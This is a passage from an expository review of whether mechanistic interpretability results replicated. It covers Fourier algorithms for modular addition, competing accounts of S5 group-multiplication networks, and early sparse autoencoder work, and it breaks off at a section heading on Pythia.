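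Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the weights, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. With a modulus of 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding noticeably used only six of them, and later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The score formula above, fitted to the network's logits with one coefficient for each of these five frequencies, explained 95% of the logits' variance.

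They then ablated frequencies in the logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. They also deleted the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from a uniform guess among 113 answers.

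The proposed mechanism alone works better than the whole network, probably because the rest of the network is mostly left over from memorisation. This is unusually strong evidence for an interpretability result. The IOI circuit, by comparison, recovers most but not all of the model's preference for the right name.

The paper's title refers to two measures that track the mechanism during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Together they divide training into three phases:

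- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400):** the network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400–9,400):** excluded loss rises, so the network depends more and more on the key frequencies even for pairs it had memorised. Its loss on unseen pairs hardly changes.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400–14,000):** weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights, removes what is left of the memorised solution. Loss on unseen pairs suddenly drops.

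So the sudden improvement comes at the end of a gradual change. The measures are better for explaining the jump than for predicting it, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. A variant that checks all 56 frequencies avoids this problem, but the team still could not predict when the jump would come.

### What the original team varied

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more seeds. Each network had three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. In every network, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing all the others improved it.

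There was no reason to expect every network to learn the same frequencies, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant, modulo 113, leaves the addition problem unchanged but can turn each frequency into a different one. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it learns.

The team also varied the modulus, the number of layers, the share of pairs used for training and the type of regularisation (a training penalty or disturbance that discourages memorising). They report that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the Fourier method. The formula did not always fit the logits closely, and in a network trained on 80% of the pairs it explained only 63.9% of their variance. In networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay, the embeddings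 were not concentrated on a few frequencies, although the formula still fitted the logits fairly well in some of them.

Grokking was less robust than the Fourier method. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised to unseen pairs without delay and still used the method. With a modulus of 53, networks did not generalise until the team made weight decay five times as strong. A reimplementation that shows no grokking is therefore not evidence against the Fourier account. The paper's appendix also contradicts itself about weight decay. It says that weaker decay delays grokking, but its epoch counts increase from about 3,000 with the weakest setting to 20,000 with the strongest.

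### A solution written down in advance

Andrey Gromov worked in the opposite direction in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which came out the same month. Gromov first wrote down weights that solve the task, then showed that training a two-layer MLP without attention finds roughly the same ones.

A solution of this kind works as follows. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and squares the result:

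$$\left(\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\psi)\right)^2$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are phases, which shift the two waves sideways. Expanding the square produces the product of the two cosines, and

$$2\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\psi) = \cos(w(a+b)+\phi+\psi) + \cos(w(a-b)+\phi-\psi).$$

Squaring therefore does the multiplication in step 2. The neuron's output weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(wc+\phi+\psi)$. If many neurons share a frequency but have random phases, nearly all the terms cancel when the network averages their contributions, leaving $\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)$, the same score as before.

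The cancellation is exact only for infinitely many neurons, so *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes Gromov's result as holding in the limit of infinite width. Most networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of squaring. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the same arrangement of waves works with ReLU. The chance of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

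Training with various optimisers, with and without regularisation, produced weights close to Gromov's. This is good independent evidence for the Fourier features, because Gromov was outside the original team and used a different architecture. The work also limits a claim by Nanda and colleagues, who saw no grokking without some form of regularisation. Gromov's networks grokked without any, although regularisation made it happen sooner. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which Gromov co-wrote, extends the solution to multiplication and to sums of many terms, and again reports that training produces similar weights.

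### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious challenge. It calls the original method the Clock and describes a second method, the Pizza, that starts from the same circles.

They trained one-layer transformers on sums modulo 59. Some had normal attention. In others, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always got equal weight, which means the attention heads can add the two inputs but can't multiply them. These networks still learned the task. Their method starts with the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

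$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name. The midpoint gives half the angle the network wants, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons can easily compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

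$$\text{Pizza score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the example with $p = 7$, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 should give 2. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre. At frequency 2, the Pizza's score for 6 + 3 is 0.90, so using several frequencies has an additional benefit for the Pizza.

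Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into two tests. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the two inputs' embeddings affect the logits in the same way. If the network uses only the midpoint, they must. *Distance irrelevance* concerns the logit of the right answer, $L$. It compares how much $L$ varies among pairs with the same difference $d = a - b$ with how much it varies over all pairs:

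$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \operatorname{std}(L \mid a-b=d)}{\operatorname{std}(L)}$$

In a Pizza network, the difference largely determines the logit, so $q$ is low.

| | Network with normal attention | Network with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Method | Clock | Pizza |

*The Clock and the Pizza* also tests the fixed-attention network by keeping one circle of its embedding at a time. In this test, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. One sentence in the paper swaps the two networks' labels.

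They then trained many networks with attention between fixed and normal. Networks with attention closer to normal tended to use the Clock, and those closer to fixed tended to use the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was closer to normal attention in wider networks, and after several tries they found a network 1,024 units wide that used the Pizza with fully normal attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, and one Clock network looked more like a Pizza early in training.

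This partially replicates the original claim. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock again in the architecture closest to the original, using a different modulus and a larger share of training pairs. But networks with a fairly small change to the attention learned modular addition differently, so the claim does not hold for networks in general.

The two methods together cover only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues classified a network only if its embedding formed clean circles, and 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task qualified. With two to four layers, 6–12% did. The others may still have Fourier features, because the filter required each of the embedding's four main directions to be close to a wave of a single frequency, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail. But some embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves,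 and Zhong and colleagues don't establish how those networks add.

### Is there one algorithm behind both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Many numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

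On this account, each frequency acts as one remainder. A ReLU neuron is active only where its wave is positive, so it picks out a set of candidate answers that includes the right one. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. An exact coset would contain all the numbers with a given remainder. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the one in all of these sets.

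The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random for a modulus $n$, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other answer by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, as long as

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For modulus $n = 113$, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues observed this growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs.

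The main exception is MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every available frequency, as Gromov's solution does. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer makes them use far fewer. Two teams using different architectures can therefore get very different numbers of frequencies without either being wrong, which helps to reconcile the earlier results. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these additions reduce the number.

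McCracken and colleagues tested the basic assumption, that neurons compute waves, more widely than earlier teams had. They replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and the networks stayed fully accurate under many training settings. They describe the first layer's inputs to ReLU as sums of waves, while the original paper, by Nanda and colleagues, described most neurons' outputs, after ReLU, as products of waves. Both descriptions can be right, because applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products.

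The evidence for the universal algorithm is harder to judge. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron that feeds a simple wave through ReLU is active on an approximate coset. Once the neurons are shown to be waves, the abstract description follows almost automatically, however the network combines them, so it is hard to think of a Fourier network that would count against it. Their result for a modulus of 66 is more specific. Networks disproportionately learned frequencies that share a factor with 66, which let neurons pick out exact cosets, as the comparison with the remainder theorem would suggest.

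The paper is thus good evidence that Fourier features are widespread, but it does not show that the Clock and the Pizza are the same at the level that Zhong and colleagues were describing. (The extension of the original method to other mathematical groups, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed, has been more controversial.)

### Does the Clock exist?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a largely overlapping team, later made the bolder claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that Clock networks are really Pizza networks and that the Clock does not occur naturally.

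Their argument starts from what a first-layer neuron receives, which is roughly

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\psi).$$

If the two phases are equal, this depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's first step. Plotting the neurons that share a frequency for all pairs of $a$ and $b$ then gives a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons keep $a$ and $b$ separate, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock would require a single circle, with one position for each value of $a + b$, which neurons of this form can't produce.

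Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on two of the original networks, one Clock and one Pizza, which Zhong and colleagues had released. In each, they looked at a group of neurons that shared a frequency. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in both groups, and both plots showed the disc.

They also trained several hundred networks of their own. (The main text gives a total of 703, but the appendix gives 703 for each of four architectures.) For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most. After adjusting for frequency, they found that neurons in networks with either kind of attention mostly preferred pairs with $a$ close to $b$, as expected if the phases are equal. On a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.02–0.03. Each differed by 0.17–0.21 from MLPs that receive the two inputs side by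 side, which form a torus.

This is a problem for the sharp distinction between Clock and Pizza, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are identical. The same paper's appendix applies Zhong and colleagues' tests to the new networks. Distance irrelevance barely separates the two kinds of attention (0.21 on a similar statistical measure), but gradient symmetricity separates them fairly well (0.78), though not in every case. Some neurons in the normal-attention networks also respond directly to $a + b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention does a little of the multiplying, a weaker version of the original paper's claim.

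The original network also looks more like a Clock than this account suggests. The Clock formula fits even a pure Pizza fairly well, because the two formulas share a factor. But Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, calculated that it explains only 81% of the variance in an artificial Pizza's logits. It explained 95% in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. A mixture of the two methods might produce the higher figure, but the Pizza formula alone would not.

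The Clock and the Pizza are most plausibly two ends of a range, with networks that use normal attention lying at various points along it. One could test this by fixing the attention weights in the original network at one half for each input. If the network still added correctly, the multiplication in its attention heads would not matter much; if it failed, the Clock description would be at least partly right.

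### Other optimisers, other networks

The most straightforward reimplementation comes from Sager and colleagues, who had no stake in the dispute. They were studying how the training procedure affects the finished network and needed a task with a known solution, so they trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, using 60% of the pairs. They replaced the standard optimiser, Adam, with eight others and tried several ways of calculating the learning signal, including one that does not use the usual gradients.

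Every version that grokked relied on Fourier features. With the standard procedure, networks got 97% of unseen pairs right when they kept only the eight strongest of the 15 frequencies, and 58% when they kept eight random ones. Accuracy was 6% with the strongest eight removed and 44% with a random eight removed.

However, the Clock formula fit the logits much less closely than in the original, explaining 57% of the variance with the standard procedure and between 42% and 90% with the others. Even so, in the two versions where Sager and colleagues tried it, the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The unexplained part of the logits had little in common from one seed to another, so there is little sign of a second shared mechanism.

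Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network, which rules out the Pizza algorithm. It does not show that the networks use the Clock algorithm, because these MLPs receive their inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks score high on this test even though their representations form a torus.

Networks that share a method can have circuits of very different sizes, depending on how they are trained. With standard training, the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the layer used about 254, and test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. A failure to match the original neuron count would therefore be weak evidence that the mechanism differs.

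Other teams have changed the network or the task further. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the Fourier method in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time. Interventions on the weights showed that high accuracy depends on the frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found cosine-shaped attention weights in networks that add several numbers, and grokking became less pronounced as the number of inputs rose from two to five. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a few key frequencies dominated in modular addition, but multiplication tended to produce a different pattern, with weights biased towards either sines or cosines.

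### Fourier features in language models

All these networks learned only modular arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same mechanism in pretrained language models. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), Fourier features have appeared in large models doing arithmetic.

Language models are a looser test of transfer because they do ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. The last digit of a sum is still addition modulo 10, so a model can use a wave that repeats every ten numbers to work out that 27 + 38 ends in 5. To get 65 rather than 75, it also needs some other information about size. Finding waves in a language model's number representations is evidence that the first step of the method carries over, but showing that the model then adds angles, as in the Clock, requires separate interventions.

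### What stays the same

The use of Fourier features is the part of the claim that replicates. Networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as waves, and their neurons mostly specialise in one frequency each. Several teams independent of the original one have found this in transformers, MLPs and a recurrent network. Few interpretability results have been shown to hold across such varied architectures.

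How networks combine the waves is less settled. The method depends on the attention, the width and whether the network adds its inputs or receives them side by side, and researchers still disagree about whether these differences make separate algorithms. The original description of step 2 is therefore best treated as a claim about one architecture.

Even the Fourier features may be somewhat less universal than the literature suggests, because nearly all these teams expected to find waves and chose measurements that detect them. Exceptions are most likely among the networks that fit the pattern least well, such as those trained with dropout and the many that Zhong and colleagues filtered out. Researchers have studied these networks far less than the clean examples.

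## What happened when two teams explained the same group-multiplication network differently?

The Fourier method for modular addition soon led to a broader claim, that small networks use matrices to solve a family of similar problems. Another team trained the same kind of network to check this and saw many of the same patterns in its weights, but concluded that the network worked differently. Later work found that each team had described part of the mechanism.

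### Six ways to reorder three objects

There are six ways to reorder the letters ABC, including leaving them unchanged. Doing one reordering after another gives the same result as one of the six, and every reordering can be undone. Mathematicians call such a set a group. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two letters and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while doing the swaps in reverse order gives CAB.

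A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two reorderings of ABC that leave C last, doing nothing and swapping the first two letters, form a subgroup. Following each with the same reordering gives a coset. The six reorderings fall into three such cosets, according to where C ends up: ABC and BAC, ACB and BCA, or CAB and CBA. If the fixed reordering comes first instead, the cosets depend on which letter ends up last.

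A matrix representation gives each reordering a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. For example:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Read from right to left, this swaps the first two letters and then the last two, giving the matrix that turns ABC into BCA. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For these matrices, the trace is the number of letters that stay in place, so it reaches its maximum of 3 only when no letter moves.

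Some representations split into smaller ones, and those that don't are called irreducible. The 3×3 matrices above contain a 2×2 irreducible representation, which rotates and reflects an equilateral triangle so that its corners change places. The "sign" representation assigns each permutation a single number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

### The matrix account

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks to combine two elements of a group. Chan and Nanda had also worked on the original modular addition paper, so they were extending their own work. Their main example was S5, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. The network looks up a vector for each input, $a$ and $b$, feeds both vectors to a layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and scores all 120 answers. It trained on 40% of the 14,400 input pairs and, like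 the addition networks, grokked.

They proposed that the network works in three steps, where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$:

1. The embeddings supply $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply these matrices to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the combined reordering.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights multiply $\rho(ab)$ by the matrix that undoes $c$ and take the trace:

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

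If $c$ is correct, multiplying by the inverse of its matrix gives the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the steps reduce to the Fourier method.

In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two irreducible representations, the sign and the "standard" representation (a 4×4 counterpart of the triangle's matrices), accounted for almost all the variance in the embeddings. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign, and two were always off. They could also reconstruct the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' activity almost perfectly. Removing the standard representation's part of $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from a uniform guess.

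The evidence was weakest for the multiplication in step 2. In the neurons that used the standard representation, $\rho(ab)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance, compared with about 77% for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately. Being able to reconstruct a matrix shows that the network contains the information, but doesn't show that the network multiplied matrices to get it. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons could do the multiplication, but only for one-dimensional representations, where it means multiplying two numbers.

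They then checked seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and concluded that every network used the same general algorithm, which they called weak universality. They rejected strong universality, the idea that networks trained in the same way learn the same specific features. Across 50 seeds on S5, most networks learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others, and the number of representations learned varied. Matrix size didn't explain which representations a network learned. Networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with 4×4 matrices, and some learned representations with 5×5 matrices.

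### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reimplemented the experiment, training 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the reorderings of six objects. The two papers have no authors in common, but the team discussed the work with Chughtai, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

When they looked at what each neuron receives from each input, before the ReLU, they found that it took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. The three letters show how this could help. Suppose a neuron checks whether C ends up last. The first reordering moves C to position $p$, and the second takes whatever is in position $q$ and puts it last. C therefore ends up last exactly when $p = q$. Give positions 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2, and let the neuron receive the value for $p$ minus the value for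 $q$:

| | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $p=2$ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| $p=3$ | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so this neuron is active in only three of the six cases where C does not end up last. A neuron with the opposite signs covers the other three. When either neuron is active, the output weights favour answers that don't put C last. Similar checks for every letter and position rule out every wrong answer. With five objects there are 25 such checks, although the trained networks also used other subgroups.

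Removing every neuron that showed no coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it only to 99% and 98% in the other two. So the coset neurons are enough to do the task. Neurons that tracked the same coset had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that tracked different cosets of closely related subgroups, even though these neurons often used the same representation.

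### Why the earlier evidence fitted both

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence could not distinguish the two accounts. The traces are the clearest example. Suppose a network scores an answer by counting how many of its letters are in the same position as in the true result. Each match means that both reorderings belong to the same coset. For the 3×3 matrices, this count equals the trace in step 3. If the true result is BCA, for instance, the answer BAC scores 1 either way, because only B is in the right place. The logits would therefore match the traces even if the network never multiplied a matrix.

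The networks' concentration on a few representations also comes partly from cosets, since a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only certain representations. The ablations don't show which explanation is right either, because the same weights are important in both. Stander and colleagues did not replicate two claims: apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings store representation matrices or that the neurons multiply them.

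The coset account also had a gap. Many subgroups of S5 involve several representations, yet each neuron that tracked such a subgroup used only one representation. Stander and colleagues observed this consistently and said they could not explain it.

### Causal tests that another algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues then tested their account by intervening on the S5 networks. If the two inputs have to cancel, reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should not hurt it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since one neuron could then do the work of two. All three predictions held, and they wrote that the last one did not follow from the matrix account.

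In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so the coset account cannot apply. The table gives mean accuracy over 128 runs for each task.

| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
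|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both, and the absolute value also lowered the loss in both. The tests were worth running because they could have refuted the coset account. But passing them was weak evidence for it, since a causal test supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result.

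### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues trained 100 new networks on S5 and found both patterns in all of them. Each neuron used a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and was constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Wu and colleagues link the two patterns through what they call a ρ-set, a set of points that the matrices only swap with one another, such as the corners of the triangle. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

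In the simplest case, there is one neuron for each pair of corners $u$ and $v$, and all these neurons share a fixed direction $d$. Together they compute

$$\text{score}(c) = -\sum_{u,v}\left(u\cdot\rho(c)\,v\right)\,\text{ReLU}\left[u\cdot\rho(a)\,d - d\cdot\rho(b)\,v\right].$$

The term $u\cdot\rho(a)\,d$ is a weighted sum of the entries of one representation matrix. It also takes only one value per corner, because it depends only on which corner $a$ exchanges for $u$, and the reorderings that exchange the same corner for $u$ form a coset. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the earlier example are the heights of a triangle's corners, measured along $d$.

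Changing $a$ or $b$ only shuffles the corners, which rearranges the terms of the sum. The score therefore depends only on how $c$ differs from the right answer, even though no step multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$. If $c$ is right, the terms become $-(u\cdot v)\,\text{ReLU}[d\cdot(u-v)]$. The ReLU is zero when $u$ and $v$ are the same corner, which removes the terms that would otherwise carry the largest penalties. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer gets the highest score for some representations, including the standard one.

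This also helps with the puzzle about seeds. The standard representation needs at least five corners and so 25 neurons, while the other 4×4 representation needs ten corners and 100 neurons, most of a 128-neuron layer. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by number of corners matches how often networks learned them in the 2023 experiments. However, three of the representations appeared about equally often, which makes the match less impressive.

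### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues judged the explanations by how much they could prove about a network, a method that Jason Gross, one of the team, had developed with others, including Lawrence Chan. Anyone can establish the accuracy of an S5 network by running it on all 14,400 pairs. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation:

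1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much it prefers the right answer to any other. If the ρ-set account holds, this margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this margin on each pair.
4. Count the pairs on which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of these.

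For example, if the margin is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 4, the network is certainly right. If they could reduce it by 12, the network may still be right, but the proof can't count that pair as correct. A bad explanation therefore makes the guarantee lower, but the guarantee is still true.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
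| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | – |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The guarantees were mostly near 100% or zero, and the 45 networks that did not fit the account contributed almost nothing to the average. In some of these, the neurons did not share a single direction $d$, and in others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks. The account did about as well on reorderings of four objects, where 48% of networks did not fit, but much worse on even reorderings of five objects, where 78% did not. The time saving also does not include the work of finding each network's corners and directions.

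The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. Stander and colleagues had not specified all the weights, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about the rest. They concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also did not build a separate proof for the matrix account. A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures what makes the network accurate, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good way to turn the explanation into a proof.

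### Same observations, different explanation

The observations in this dispute replicated much better than the explanations. Three teams trained their own networks and found neurons that concentrate on single representations. The coset pattern that Stander and colleagues discovered reappeared in all 100 later S5 networks, but the account of how the neurons work together changed. The original verdict on universality also needs revising. The evidence that networks trained from different seeds learn different representations still stands, but the claim that they all share one algorithm is now in doubt, since even the best available account fully fits only about half of them.

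*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case to show that peer review isn't enough. Both original papers passed review and looked credible, but they contradicted each other, and outsiders had no way to tell which to trust. Lan and colleagues therefore argue for shared auditing guidelines and a platform for continuous review.

They are right about peer review, but their claim that inconsistent methods made the two results incomparable doesn't fit the history well. Stander and colleagues copied the earlier set-up, and Wu and colleagues traced the disagreement to structure that both teams had overlooked. Standardising the experiments would not have revealed that structure. If a guideline had required each team to run its causal tests on a network known to work differently, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53, the results would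 at least have shown that the coset account needed stronger evidence.

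## Did outsiders reproduce sparse autoencoder features in small language models?

Anyone with a language model and a graphics card can train a sparse autoencoder and inspect the features it finds. Several groups did this in 2023 and 2024, and most of them released their code or trained dictionaries. All of them found features that a person could label. The share of such features in a dictionary is much less certain, because few groups checked more than a handful by hand.

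### More features than neurons

Many neurons in an MLP respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small Anthropic model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons, with each feature given its own direction in activation space, usually spread over many neurons.

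A model can represent more features than it has neurons because most features are inactive most of the time. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120° apart. Each feature's strength is read by projecting the activations onto its direction and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU does. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, they interfere, and the reading for each is only 0.5. The interference gets worse as more features are active together.

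A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It takes an activation vector $x$, calculates a list of feature activations $f$, and uses them to rebuild the vector as $\hat x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is one feature's direction. The encoder matrix $W_e$ detects which features are present, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations:

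$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstruction worse. The loss has no term for what a feature means, so researchers have to label the features afterwards.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate activations. Suppose one feature has to reproduce the number 2 and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss $(2-f)^2 + f$ is smallest at $f = 1.5$, not 2. Longer directions with smaller activations would also reduce the penalty without changing the output, so researchers normally fix the length of every direction at 1.

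Dead features are a harder problem. If the ReLU returns zero for a feature on every input, the feature gets no gradient, so training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points in training, they took every feature that had not activated for 12,500 steps and pointed it toward an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They gave it small encoder weights so that it would activate only weakly at first.

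### Conjecture's interim result

The approach took off after Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, built artificial activations from known features so that they could check the autoencoder's answers. For each true feature $g$ in the set $G$, they found the most similar direction $d$ in the learned dictionary $D$ and averaged the similarities:

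$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{d \in D} \cos(g, d).$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery. The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true features across an almost tenfold range of $\lambda$. It also did so with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set, which matters because nobody knows how many features a real model has.

The results for a real six-layer language model were unclear. The team had no known features to compare against, so they relied on indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data, such as the point at which dead features start to appear. These signs looked different in the language model, and the team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had found the right features. Their follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023), used a tiny model with 64 neurons per MLP layer, and the results looked much more like those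 from the artificial data. They estimated that one layer had roughly 600 easily labelled features, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They suspected that they had badly undertrained the earlier autoencoders.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so replicators had to write their own. In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith reimplemented the experiment on artificial data and released their code. Two weeks later they reported the same core results as the follow-up, using a small transformer of their own. Many of the features had a clear theme in the text that activated them most strongly, but the two had not yet compared the features with neurons.

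Reimplementing the code also exposed a mistake that rerunning the original would have repeated. Conjecture had divided the penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so larger dictionaries needed a larger $\lambda$ and good settings were harder to find. In a later comment on the report, one of its authors regretted this choice and credited Smith with spotting the problem.

### A parallel result on Pythia

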